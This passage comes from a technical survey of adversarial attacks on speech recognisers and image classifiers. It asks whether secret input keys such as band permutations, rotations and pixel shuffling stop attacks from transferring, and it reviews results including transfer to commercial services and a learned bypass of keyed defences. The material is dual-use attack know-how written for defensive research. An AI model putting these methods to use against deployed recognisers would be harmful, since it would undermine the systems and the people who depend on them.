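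Data augmentation can also break the symmetry. SpecAugment, a common method in speech recognition, blanks out runs of neighbouring frequency bands during training so that the recogniser learns to cope without them. If blanking comes before scrambling, the keyed and ordinary recognisers lose the same bands. If it comes after, each blanked run contains bands from across the spectrum, so the keyed recogniser learns to cope with a different kind of damage.

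### Rotations under Adam

Most large recognisers are trained with Adam or a close relative, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. It divides a running average of the weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. The first step therefore depends on little more than the gradient's sign.

Suppose the gradient for two weights is (5, 2). Adam moves both weights by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). The rotation with entries 0.6 and 0.8 from the previous section turns the gradient into (1.4, 5.2). Adam again moves in the direction (1, 1), but in the rotated coordinates. In the original bands, this direction is (1.4, −0.2), so the second weight moves the opposite way. A permutation would only have swapped the two gradients, and a sign flip would have flipped the gradient and the step together.

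*Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that gradient descent is equivariant under rotations and that Adam is not. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) shows that permutations combined with sign flips are the only orthogonal transformations under which Adam is equivariant for every sequence of gradients. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) reports that the newer optimiser Muon is also equivariant under rotations, so a rotation key would gain nothing from training with Muon or gradient descent.

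A rotated recogniser trained with Adam may therefore differ systematically from an ordinary one. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but differed by a rotation inside their attention heads. Under Adam, the pairs diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine attention differed by 56%. However, these models were not speech recognisers, and the rotation was inside the network rather than on its input. Two different seeds might well produce equally large differences, so the result does not establish that a rotation reduces transfer more than retraining does. Singh also cites work in which Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of their weights, which suggests that a rotation key could reduce accuracy somewhat.

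### The seed baseline

Let $F$ be a recogniser trained without a key and $F_k$ one trained with key $k$, both as functions of the waveform. When the conditions in the table hold, $F_k$ has the same distribution as $F$ for every key. An attacker without query access computes a recording $x^*$ on a surrogate, independently of the target's random start, so

$$\Pr[x^* \text{ fools } F_k] = \Pr[x^* \text{ fools } F].$$

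The right-hand side is the seed baseline, and the key cannot improve on it. Every recogniser trained from scratch already has a secret of this kind, the random numbers it started from, and adding a key is like drawing them again.

Ng's definition, which considers one input at a time, is enough for this equation. Li and colleagues prove the stronger property that the whole function has the same distribution. Their version also covers attackers who send queries, since a keyed recogniser's answers follow the same distribution as an ordinary one's. The result also applies when a company gives each device its own key. A recording computed on one device then works on another as often as it would if their recognisers differed only in training seed.

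A useful experiment therefore needs at least both several keyed recognisers with different keys and several ordinary ones with different seeds, all matched in size, training data and training length. Wong and Shen found almost no transfer between two unkeyed Whisper models of different sizes, so a defender who computed attacks on one size and tested them on a keyed model of the other could wrongly attribute the low transfer to the key. Several seeds are needed because transfer varies between pairs of models. If these conditions hold and a permutation still seems to beat the baseline, the most likely explanation is chance or an unnoticed difference in training.

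### Whisper

Whisper's first layer is a convolution, which might suggest that the order of the bands matters. But the encoder code in Mintlify's documentation of Whisper defines a one-dimensional convolution with the mel bands as its input channels. Each filter covers all 80 bands in three successive columns, with 240 weights, and slides only along time. If $\phi_t$ is column $t$ and $W_j$ contains the weights for the column at offset $j$, then

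$$\sum_{j=-1}^{1} W_j A^{-1} A\,\phi_{t+j} = \sum_{j=-1}^{1} W_j\,\phi_{t+j}.$$

The cancellation is exact for any invertible scrambling of the bands, as long as every column uses the same one. It still holds when the program adds zeros at the ends of a segment, because $A$ leaves zeros unchanged.

Whisper's original training also meets the conditions for permutations and sign flips, judging by the settings that Radford and colleagues list. They drew the starting weights from a normal distribution and trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks all weights in the same proportion. They limited the length of the gradient, which reordering does not affect, and scaled all the bands together. They used no data augmentation until the second version of the largest model, when they added SpecAugment. For that version, the order of masking and scrambling would matter.

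A Whisper model trained from scratch on permuted or sign-flipped bands should therefore be no harder to attack than another Whisper model trained with a new seed, apart from tiny rounding differences. A rotation might give more or less protection, because Adam scales each parameter's update separately. The argument does not depend on the number of keys, so the roughly $2^{395}$ possible orders of 80 bands give no more protection than a new seed does.

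### Recognisers on which a key can matter

The cancellation fails if the first layer compares neighbouring frequencies. Suppose a filter with weights (1, −1) slides along the four features (1, 2, 3, 4), subtracting each band from the one before. Its three outputs are all −1. After the reordering it receives (3, 1, 4, 2) and outputs 2, −3 and 2. None of the original neighbours are still next to each other, so no choice of two weights can recover the original comparisons. Later layers might still combine the separated bands, but the network has to learn to do so and may learn a different function.

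Some versions of DeepSpeech 2 have a first layer whose filters slide only along time, as in Whisper, and in these the key cancels. Other versions use two-dimensional filters, which cover a small patch of the spectrogram and slide along both time and frequency, so permuting the frequency bands can change what the recogniser computes. Many image classifiers also use two-dimensional filters, so a key could reduce transfer between them and still do nothing for Whisper.

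However, two-dimensional filters don't guarantee that a key changes what the recogniser computes. For their three-by-three patches, Niwa and colleagues changed the first layer's stride (the distance each filter moves) to three so that the filters lined up with the patches. Each filter then covered one whole patch at each position and could undo the key. A defender who wants the key to have an effect should avoid this alignment.

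A key is likely to reduce a network's accuracy or increase the training data it needs. Li and colleagues describe a task that a convolutional network can learn from a fixed number of examples, however many features the input has, while a fully connected network needs a number that grows with the square of the number of features. The convolutional network needs fewer examples because its structure matches the order of the features. A key that hides this order removes the advantage, which suggests that these effects will tend to be largest in the networks that keys can help protect.

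For wav2vec 2.0, which takes the raw waveform as input, a key could scramble short blocks of samples. The first filters cover ten samples with a stride of five. If the blocks are five samples long and aligned with the filters, each filter position covers exactly two whole blocks, and the filter weights can undo the key. With blocks of ten samples, every second filter position straddles two blocks, and one set of weights cannot undo the key at both kinds of position. Niwa and colleagues avoided this problem in HuBERT, a similar waveform model, by changing the stride to ten. A defender could also permute the learned vectors that come out of the convolutions, but the key cancels in a later layer that mixes all their entries.

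Shuffling time also breaks the argument for Whisper, because its filters combine neighbouring columns and the encoder then adds a fixed code for each position. Long blocks, though, disturb the first layer only slightly. If the key shuffles blocks of 100 columns, or one second, only the two columns at the edges of each block get a wrong neighbour, and the first filters respond to the other 98 as before. The later layers still receive the speech in a changed order, and algebra alone is not enough to determine how much of the attack survives. A key that gave each column its own order of bands would disturb the first layer much more, because that layer's filters use the same weights at every time step, but it would also make the recogniser much harder to train.

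Discarding features breaks the argument in a different way, because the matrix is no longer invertible. Suppose the key keeps bands 1, 3 and 4 in the example and the weights stay the same. The attacker's noise now raises the score by $0.2 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.3$ instead of 0.4, so it keeps three quarters of its effect. Retraining would change the weights and could make this increase larger or smaller. The recogniser also loses the speech information in the discarded band, although neighbouring mel bands overlap and so share some of it. The argument does not cover a secret filterbank either, because that changes $\phi$ itself.

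### Fine-tuning from public weights

If the defender fine-tunes a public model such as Whisper, the starting weights no longer treat all bands alike, because the first layer was trained with the bands in a fixed order. The key's effect then depends on how the defender handles that layer.

The defender can reorder the public weights to match the key, which preserves the model's accuracy from the start. For permutations and sign flips, fine-tuning with Adam then proceeds exactly as it would without a key. The resulting model is therefore as vulnerable to attacks computed on the public model as one fine-tuned without a key.

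Alternatively, the defender can replace the first layer with new random weights and keep the rest. Li and colleagues note that only the first layer's starting weights need to be symmetric, so the keyed model again has the same distribution as a model without a key whose first layer was also replaced. That unkeyed model is the baseline for such an experiment, because a comparison with normal fine-tuning would mix the effect of the new layer with that of the key.

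If the defender keeps the public weights and feeds them scrambled features, the effective weights before fine-tuning are $W_{\text{public}}A$. For permutations and sign flips, this is equivalent to leaving the features alone and scrambling the public model's first-layer weights. Fine-tuning can undo the scrambling completely by learning $W_{\text{public}}A^{-1}$, which restores the public model and makes the attacks computed on it effective again. If fine-tuning undoes the scrambling only partly, the gradients may be less well aligned, but the recogniser may also be less accurate. A defender who sees transfer fall should therefore check the word error rate on clean speech before concluding that the key is responsible.

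## Measured transfer between speech recognisers that have no key

A key can only stop attacks that would otherwise transfer. Researchers who tested recognisers without keys have reported results ranging from no transfer to the loss of almost the whole transcript, so a key could help some recognisers far more than others.

### Targeted attacks on older recognisers

Early evidence suggested that there were few transferable attacks for a secret key to stop. The *SoK* survey found that targeted attacks almost never transferred between speech recognisers, even between copies trained with the same data, settings and random seed. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues looked for the reason by changing one part of a recogniser at a time.

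They could not do this with a full-size recogniser, because the transfer rate on DeepSpeech was 0% whatever they changed. They built a keyword recogniser with about 250,000 weights, which identified the spoken digits one to nine in one-second recordings. It computed MFCCs, passed them through a recurrent network (which processes the frames in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones) and output one character per frame. They trained five copies, computed attacks to make each copy output each of the eight wrong digits, and tried the results on the other four copies. An attack counted as transferred only if the other copy output the chosen digit, which happened 42% of the time. They then made six changes, one at a time, and retrained.

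| Change to the keyword recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of audio | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of the recurrent network | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of one character per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four words per recording instead of one | 4% |

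If each word transfers independently with probability 0.42, all four succeed with probability $0.42^4 \approx 3\%$, which would explain most of the 4% measured in the last row. For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two in a million. Targeted attacks on long sentences can therefore fail almost every time, even if the noise changes many individual words.

The MFCC result bears most directly on feature-based defences. All five copies computed identical MFCCs, yet transfer was lower than with learned features. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that MFCCs smooth the input and so help the network learn decision boundaries that are harder to attack. If so, the benefit comes from a fixed, public computation, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that a secret one would reduce transfer further.

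It is also unclear how far the six factors apply to larger systems. Replacing the recurrent network doubled transfer in the keyword recogniser. But when the same researchers trained full-size recognisers without recurrent networks on 1,000 hours of speech, no attack transferred between them. They concluded that existing gradient-based attacks were unlikely to achieve targeted transfer against real recognisers.

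### Models pretrained on unlabelled speech

That conclusion did not hold for the next generation of models, such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. These models first go through self-supervised pretraining, in which they learn from unlabelled speech, for example by predicting hidden parts of it. They then learn from transcribed speech. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) found in *Watch What You Pretrain For* that targeted attacks transfer between such models.

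The attack added noise to 85 recordings of read sentences, at 30 dB below the speech, or one thousandth of its power. Each recording's target was an unrelated sentence of similar length. To keep the noise from fitting one surrogate too closely, the attack optimised it against a wav2vec 2.0 model and a HuBERT model together for 10,000 steps, and kept the version that worked best on a third model. It also left dropout switched on, so random parts of the surrogates were disabled at each step.

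The success score is one minus the WER against the attacker's sentence, so it gives credit for partly correct sentences. Success ranged from 50% to 81% on six other recognisers pretrained on unlabelled speech from the same audiobook collections as the surrogates. It was about 20% on two pretrained partly or wholly on other speech, and 6–8% on four without self-supervised pretraining. The keyword experiment required an exact match, so its percentages are not directly comparable with these.

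In a second experiment, Olivier and colleagues held the architecture constant and compared pretrained wav2vec 2.0 models with ones they trained from scratch, this time scoring attacks by the percentage of matching characters. Two unrelated sentences agree on 15–20% of characters, so only higher scores indicate transfer. Attacks between separately pretrained models scored 25–47%. Attacks from pretrained models on those trained from scratch scored 7–11%, and attacks between two models trained from scratch scored about 20%, which is roughly chance. The models trained from scratch were less accurate, but a pretrained model with a similar error rate, fine-tuned on only ten hours of speech, was still vulnerable, at about 43%, so lower accuracy does not explain the difference. The researchers argue that self-supervised pretraining leads different models to learn overlapping features.

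The same recordings did much more damage as untargeted attacks. All eight recognisers with self-supervised pretraining got essentially every word wrong. Even the four without it, on which the targeted attack failed, had WERs of 63–91%.

### From a public model to its fine-tuned descendants

Adversarial audio transfers best when the private recogniser is derived from the attacker's surrogate. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned four public models on about 30 hours each of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. The models were two versions of Whisper, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0, and MMS, which covers more than 1,000 languages and, like wav2vec 2.0, takes the waveform as input. The researchers computed untargeted noise at 27 dB on each public model and passed the noisy recordings to its fine-tuned versions. The table gives WERs in per cent, averaged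 over the three languages. The last two columns are for models that the researchers trained to resist attacks.

| Public model | Fine-tuned, clean speech | Fine-tuned, attacked | Standard adversarial training, attacked | TransferBreaker, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | 15.6 | 93.4 | 48.4 | 27.5 |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 15.7 | 83.4 | 43.4 | 26.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR | 18.3 | 100.4 | 41.4 | 31.4 |
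| MMS 1B | 15.9 | 93.1 | 38.0 | 26.4 |
| Average | 16.4 | 92.6 | 42.8 | 27.8 |

Ordinary noise of this strength would barely raise the WER. Background speech at 15 dB, which had about 16 times the power of the adversarial noise, raised the WER of the fine-tuned Polish Whisper medium from 9.6% to 12.9%, whereas the adversarial noise raised it to 86.7%.

More fine-tuning hardly helps. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Polish parliamentary speech, increasing the amount from 30 hours to 1,000. Clean accuracy improved steadily, but the attacked WER fell by only four or five points and remained at about 82%. A company with a large private archive is therefore almost as exposed as one with a small archive, provided that both start from the same public model. The researchers did not repeat the training runs, so differences of a point or two in the table mean little, but the jump from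 16% to 93% is far too large and consistent to be chance.

### Training away the alignment

The defence in the last column, TransferBreaker, reduces by training the same alignment that a key is supposed to reduce by scrambling. Standard adversarial training computes attacks on the model that is being trained. If $g$ is the gradient of that model's loss and each audio sample may change by at most $\epsilon$, the training approximately minimises the average of

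$$\ell + \epsilon \|g\|_1,$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This asks the model to resist noise in every direction. TransferBreaker's main component computes the attacks on the public model instead, and approximately minimises the average of

$$\ell + \epsilon\, g^\top u,$$

where $u$ is the public model's noise, scaled so that no sample changes by more than 1. Only the part of the gradient that lies along the public model's attack now counts. The model can remain sensitive in other directions, which an attacker with only the public model would not find.

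Nafez and colleagues add two more components. One keeps the private model's internal representation of an attacked recording close to the public model's representation of the clean recording. The other computes some of the training attacks from a mixture of the two models' gradients. The complete defence lowered the attacked WER from 92.6% to 27.8%, while the clean WER rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. In the Polish and Portuguese tests, seven other attacks, four of them designed to improve transfer, raised the WER by at most 3.6 points more than the researchers' own attack did.

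The main drawback is the extra computation, since each pass through the training data takes 12 to 13 times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning. A keyed recogniser that came close to 27.8% under the same attack, with similar accuracy on clean speech, would be a defence that needs much less computation.

### An attacker who copies the defence

The 27.8% figure applies to an attacker who uses only the public model. In a harder test, the attacker knows the whole training procedure and uses it to train a surrogate on other data, here audiobook recordings in Polish and Portuguese. Averaged over three models and the two languages, the defended recognisers' WER rises from 24.0% under the public-model attack to 43.1% under the surrogate attack. Standard adversarial training gives 45.0% in this test, so most of TransferBreaker's advantage disappears.

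With only its main component, TransferBreaker does even worse under the surrogate attack, with a WER of 56.7%. Under the public-model attack, its WER is 23.0%, slightly better than that of the complete defence. Someone who tested only the public-model attack would therefore have chosen the weaker defence. Testing a keyed recogniser only against ordinary surrogates could lead to the same mistake.

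Nafez and colleagues then gave the attacker the private training data as well, so that surrogate and target differed only in the random seed. This is a direct measurement of the seed baseline, though for models that start from the same public weights and have been adversarially trained. Averaged over Whisper medium and wav2vec 2.0 in both languages, the results were:

| Attack computed on | WER of the defended recogniser |
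|---|---|
| No attack | 17.0% |
| The public model | 25.9% |
| A surrogate trained on audiobooks | 44.6% |
| A surrogate trained on the same data with another seed | 49.1% |
| The defended recogniser itself | 57.8% |

The white-box attack adds about 41 points to the clean WER, and the attack from the other seed adds about 32, roughly four fifths as much. A key that has no more effect than a new fine-tuning seed would therefore leave a recogniser of this kind almost as exposed as before. Keeping the training data private does not help much either, since the attack from the audiobook surrogate still does about two thirds of the white-box damage.

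### Cleaning the audio first

A defender can also process the audio before recognition, without changing the fine-tuned model. Nafez and colleagues tried two such methods with Whisper medium. A speech denoiser called CleanUNet reduced the WER on attacked audio from 86.7% to 64.2% in Polish and from 83.6% to 62.5% in Portuguese, and raised the WER on clean audio by less than two points. A diffusion model, which adds random noise and then removes it together with some of the adversarial noise, reduced the WER on attacked audio to 51.8% in Polish and 54.4% in Portuguese. But it more than doubled the WER on clean audio, to 23.1% and 29.4%.

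Both methods leave the recogniser's weights unchanged, so any noise that survives the cleaning step still acts on a model closely aligned with the public one. The attacker in these tests also ignored that step, and one who included it when computing the noise would probably do better.

### From CTC models to Whisper

When the surrogate and target share no weights, the results depend heavily on the kind of model. *Hearing the Unspoken* describes an attack on live speech, where the attacker cannot wait for the sentence to end. A program listens for one to four seconds, a language model predicts the next words, and a neural network uses both to generate noise for a three-second stretch of the speech that follows. The noise is at 20 dB, five times the power that Nafez and colleagues allow. The researchers trained the generator against either wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, then tested the same noise on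 other recognisers. The table shows WERs over whole recordings, in per cent, with no delay between listening and attacking.

| Seconds heard first | wav2vec 2.0 on itself | wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT | HuBERT on itself | HuBERT to wav2vec 2.0 | wav2vec 2.0 to Whisper small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6 | 19.1 | 21.2 | 12.0 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 32.7 | 19.0 | 25.2 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
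| 4 | 20.6 | 9.1 | 15.0 | 6.7 | 4.1 |

Without an attack, the WER is about 2% for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and about 4% for Whisper. A substantial part of the attack's effect usually transfers between the two CTC models, and more transfers from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT than in the other direction. The figures understate the damage to the attacked part, because most of each recording is untouched. HuBERT's median WER within the three attacked seconds was 56% in the best case for the attacker.

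Whisper was almost unaffected, with a median of zero errors in those three seconds. The researchers tried three other versions of the attack: a generator trained against HuBERT, one that received a transcript of the attacked stretch in place of a prediction, and a single noise pattern for all recordings. None raised Whisper's WER above 5.3%.

They suggest three reasons. Whisper's decoder can use context to fill in a damaged word, its encoder has clean audio on both sides of the attacked stretch, and the model computes a log-mel spectrogram, whereas the CTC models learn their own filters. The experiment cannot separate these reasons because Whisper differs from the CTC models in all three ways. This limits how far the result supports a feature-based defence, since only the last reason concerns features.

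Quieter noise computed on Whisper itself ruined most of the transcripts from its fine-tuned versions, so Whisper is not robust in general. However, a shared architecture is not always enough for an attack to transfer, as Wong and Shen found with Whisper models of different sizes.

### Louder attacks on commercial services

Attackers who accept more audible changes can cross the boundary between model families. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, computed attacks on DeepSpeech 2 and tested them on Whisper large-v3 and two Chinese commercial services, Alibaba and iFlytek. The attacker chooses a sentence and a recording $x_t$ of someone saying it. To the usual loss they add

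$$1 - \cos\left(E(x+\delta),\, E(x_t)\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the noise and $E$ gives the output of one layer of a speech model such as WavLM, a relative of wav2vec 2.0. The added term makes the altered recording resemble the attacker's recording acoustically, as well as pushing the surrogate towards the attacker's text.

Although the attacks aim to make the recogniser output a chosen sentence, Jin and colleagues count a transferred attack as successful if the recogniser gets more than half of the characters wrong. Adding the new term to a standard attack raised the success rate from 29.5% to 60.0% on Whisper, from 26.0% to 62.0% on iFlytek and from 12.5% to 38.5% on Alibaba. The signal-to-noise ratio stayed at about 8.8 dB, so the improvement does not come from louder noise. But that noise has about 65 times the power allowed at 27 dB, and the recordings scored only 1.7 out of 5 on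 an automatic quality rating.

Early layers, which represent basic acoustic patterns, improved transfer most, and the benefit shrank with depth. The researchers attribute this to later layers depending more on how a particular model was trained. If they are right, this is a problem for keyed features. Shuffling mel bands changes how the recogniser receives the acoustic patterns, but the recogniser still has to use them to recognise speech, so an attack that makes one sentence sound more like another might survive the key. The researchers did not test a keyed recogniser.

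*Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses transfer to protect speakers from mass surveillance. Its system, AudioShield, alters a caller's speech so that a person can still understand it but an eavesdropper's recogniser cannot. AudioShield compresses the speech into a list of numbers with an autoencoder, adds one fixed pattern to the list, and decodes the result back into sound. The researchers optimised the pattern in advance on DeepSpeech 2, with "open the door" as the target text, so it works for any speech without further optimisation.

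They tested 2,000 short recordings and counted a success if at least half of the characters were wrong.

| Recogniser | Success rate of AudioShield |
|---|---|
| Google | 90.6% |
| Amazon | 77.8% |
| iFlytek | 80.1% |
| Alibaba | 81.1% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 85.4% |
| Qwen-Audio (built on a language model) | 77.2% |
| MooER (built on a language model) | 80.0% |

On unaltered speech, the four commercial services had WERs below 5%. Three earlier methods, which add a fixed noise to the waveform, averaged between 38% and 54% on these services. AudioShield's success rate on iFlytek varied with the target text, from 56% to 82% across ten texts. The average was 71%, so "open the door" was one of the better choices.

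These rates cannot be compared with those for quiet noise, because AudioShield limits the change to the compressed numbers rather than to the waveform. An automatic rating of speech quality fell from 4.0 to about 2.5 out of 5, and 49 listeners rated the altered speech 2.9 on average. Some of the errors may also come from the compression. Still, the researchers computed the pattern without queries, using a recogniser much older than most of its targets.

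In this setting, the eavesdropper owns the recogniser. If a secret key did prevent transfer, it would also help surveillance systems defeat tools such as AudioShield.

### Which recognisers have most to gain

Shared weights are the strongest predictor of transfer. The owner of a model fine-tuned from a public one therefore has the most to gain from a secret key. In experiments by Nafez and colleagues, transferred noise added 76 points to the average WER, and a perfect key could remove all of them. Such a model is also the hardest to protect, because the key has to break the similarity between the two models, which 1,000 hours of further training left almost intact.

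An organisation that pretrains its own wav2vec-style model on private speech could also benefit greatly from a key, since untargeted attacks transferred fully even to models pretrained on different data. An organisation that trains an unusual design from scratch has less reason to use a key against quiet noise. The live attack computed on wav2vec 2.0 raised Whisper's WER by an average of only about 0.3 points, which is the most a key could remove. This low transfer may not last, because it could rise sharply if someone published a closely related model.

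The risk also depends on the attacker's aim. Forcing a complete sentence requires a surrogate very similar to the target, so dictation services are already fairly safe from such attacks unless they use self-supervised models or models derived from public ones. Voice assistants that accept commands of one or two words are more exposed because fewer words have to transfer. Both may still be vulnerable to untargeted attacks, which caused errors even in recognisers on which targeted attacks failed.

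The evidence is weakest on features, which are what a key changes. Only Abdullah and colleagues varied the features alone. In their keyword recogniser, attacks transferred less between models that shared fixed MFCCs than between models that learned their features. In their full-size recogniser, the targeted transfer rate was zero either way. Keyed defences require that two recognisers which differ only in their features be safe from each other's attacks. The other comparisons cannot show this because they change the architecture, the training or both along with the features.

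## Experiments with secret keys in image classification

Image researchers have trained many classifiers that differ almost only in their secret key, a comparison that speech research mostly lacks. In the early experiments, the attacker used an ordinary classifier as the surrogate. The attacker could train a surrogate with their own key in only some of the later experiments.

The experiments use four standard image datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing in the same format. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual noise limit is 8/255, which means the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

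### Permuting the whole picture

In their 2018 experiment, Taran and colleagues rearranged all 784 pixels of an MNIST or Fashion-MNIST image in one secret order. They computed attacks on an ordinary classifier and tried them on a keyed one with the same architecture. The attacker never trained a surrogate on permuted images. The main attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class.

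On MNIST, three versions of this attack fooled the ordinary classifier essentially every time, but the keyed classifier mislabelled only 9–15% of the attacked images, compared with 3% of clean ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the keyed classifier's error rose from 11.5% to 12–13%. The cruder fast gradient sign method transferred better, raising the error to 18% on MNIST and 27.5% on Fashion-MNIST.

Taran and colleagues did not test a second ordinary classifier, so these figures include the effect of retraining. That effect may be large, because an attack that makes the smallest possible change barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary, and another network's boundary will be in a slightly different place. Shumailov and colleagues tried a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack on two MNIST networks without keys that differed only in their random starting weights. The second network mislabelled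 about 13% of the images. The networks and attack settings differed from those in the 2018 experiment, but the similar error rates suggest that the permutation may have had no more effect than a change of starting weights.

The next year, Taran and colleagues combined several classifiers, each with its own key, by adding up their class scores. They also moved on to CIFAR-10, where a single permutation raised the error on clean photographs from 21% to 47%. Combining 25 classifiers reduced it only to 39%. The attacks hardly raised the error further, but 39% is already too high for the system to be of much use.

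Their second design lost no accuracy. It uses a discrete cosine transform to express the image as a sum of waves, flips the signs of a secret selection of coefficients within one range of frequencies, and converts the result back into an image. This preserves most of the local detail. With 15 classifiers that used this design, the CIFAR-10 error was 19% on clean images and 21–23% on attacked ones.

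They also set the coefficients to zero instead of flipping their signs. The frequency ranges were fixed, so nothing about the transformation was secret. With three classifiers, the error on attacked photographs was 23–27%, compared with 22–26% for secret sign flips. The key therefore seems to explain very little of the protection. In both tests the attacks were generated on an ordinary classifier, and an attacker who knew about the fixed transformation could have included it in the surrogate.

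### Keys inside the network

Sitatapatra, by Shumailov and colleagues, puts the key in the network without altering the picture. A key includes an inequality such as $2x^2 + 3x + 5 < 6$, where $x$ is the output of a unit in an intermediate layer. Training penalises outputs that violate the inequality, so clean pictures rarely produce such outputs, and a detector flags any picture that does. The key also sets random scaling factors inside the network.

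Shumailov and colleagues give the attacker a surrogate trained on the same data with a different key. They also report transfer between two networks that have no keys and differ only in their random initialisation, a seed baseline that few studies include. The table shows the target's accuracy, in per cent, on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs, for attacks whose noise was about equally large with and without keys.

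| Attack | Small network, different seeds | Small network, different keys | Detected | ResNet18, different seeds | ResNet18, different keys | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, limit 0.02 | 24.2 | 38.6 | 1.9 | 50.2 | 59.4 | 1.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner, smaller steps | 10.5 | 11.5 | 67.4 | 15.0 | 20.6 | 95.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner, larger steps | 11.0 | 13.9 | 92.0 | 12.8 | 11.7 | 96.1 |

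The keys alone raised accuracy by at most 14 percentage points, and in one case accuracy fell slightly. Part of the improvement against the fast gradient sign method comes from a weaker attack, because the keyed ResNet18 surrogate correctly labelled 39% of the adversarial photographs made against it, compared with 18% for the surrogate without a key.

The detector contributed much more, but mainly against heavy noise. The Carlini–Wagner attacks in the table changed a typical colour value by at least 18% of its range. A PGD attack that made much smaller changes reduced the keyed ResNet18's accuracy to 61%, and the detector flagged only 0.3% of those photographs.

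Keys also have to differ enough to stop attacks from transferring between them. When Shumailov and colleagues changed only the coefficient 3 in the example above to 4, attacks transferred almost completely in one direction. Similar keys make it harder to trace an attack to its source. With four possible keys, two of them similar, a program identified the right one for 72% of fast gradient sign attacks but only 40% of a mixture of attacks.

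### Shuffling within small blocks

To keep more local detail, *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) divided each CIFAR-10 photograph into blocks and shuffled the colour values only within each block, using the same order for every block. A block of 4 × 4 pixels has 48 colour values, so there are $48! \approx 10^{61}$ possible orders. Clean accuracy fell as larger blocks let the key move values further, from 94.1% with 2 × 2 blocks to 91.6% with 4 × 4, 85.4% with 8 × 8 and 73.5% with 16 × 16.

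With 4 × 4 blocks and noise of 8/255, accuracy was still 89.7%, compared with 46% for a network with standard adversarial training. The attacker had the keyed network's weights but not the key, and did not train a surrogate. They shuffled the photograph under a guessed key, ran PGD on the result and reversed the shuffling. This is a weak test, because the network's gradient for an input in the wrong order may not resemble its gradient for the right order.

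In their 2021 extension, AprilPyone and Kiya added two more transformations. One, bit flipping, replaces a value $v$ with $255 - v$ at half of the positions in a block. The other uses the secret lookup table described earlier. With the lookup table, accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs was 71.4%, close to an ordinary network's 73.7% on clean ones. For comparison, they also retrained networks with the whole-picture permutation of Taran and colleagues. The accuracy of these networks on clean images was 65% for CIFAR-10 and only 10% for ImageNet.

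The extension tested stronger attackers on CIFAR-10. One knew the network's weights and started from a guessed key, swapping two positions at a time and keeping each swap that made the network more accurate. Its attack success rate was 78% against bit flipping but below 4% against shuffling and the lookup table. Another attacker trained a surrogate model under their own key, and the resulting attacks succeeded on 1.5% to 6.4% of the images.

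The second attacker's low success is the paper's best evidence that different keys prevent transfer. The result is plausible because these networks have filters that compare neighbouring pixels, and a key can change what the networks learn. But AprilPyone and Kiya did not measure transfer between two networks without keys under the same attack, and they report only one surrogate for each transformation. Later experiments suggest that a single surrogate trained under the attacker's own key is a poor choice.

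### Attacking without the key

AprilPyone and Kiya promised protection even if someone stole the trained weights. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, showed that block-wise pixel shuffling does not keep this promise. Their attack, the parametric bypass approximation, replaces the secret transformation with one that the attacker learns. The attacker freezes the stolen classifier, puts a small trainable layer in front of it, and trains only that layer on ordinary labelled pictures until the classifier gives the right labels. In symbols, the attacker looks for

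$$\psi^{*} = \arg\min_{\psi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\ell\left(f_{\hat\theta}(h_\psi(x)),\, y\right)\right],$$

where $f_{\hat\theta}$ is the stolen classifier with its weights fixed, and $h_\psi$ is the new layer with adjustable weights $\psi$. The attacker then runs PGD on the combination and sends the finished picture to the real system.

The method works because the stolen weights contain information about the kind of input they were trained on. It never computes the secret transformation or searches for the key, so the $10^{61}$ possible orders do not slow it down. A single linear layer was enough for pixel shuffling.

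Rusu and colleagues also tested their own keyed defence, LINAC. For every picture, it trains a small neural network to predict the colour at each position, then passes that network's internal values to the classifier. The key fixes the network's random starting weights and the order of its training. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255, in per cent. A picture counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly without noise and under all four attack methods they tried.

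| Where the attacker computed the noise | Block-wise pixel shuffling | LINAC |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97.0 | 93.1 |
| Ordinary classifier | 60.7 | 81.9 |
| Classifier with adversarial training ($\ell_\infty$ noise) | 30.6 | 55.0 |
| Classifier with adversarial training ($\ell_2$ noise) | 21.2 | 39.2 |
| Ten surrogates under the attacker's own keys | not tested | 75.6 |
| Parametric bypass approximation | 0.0 | 35.3 |

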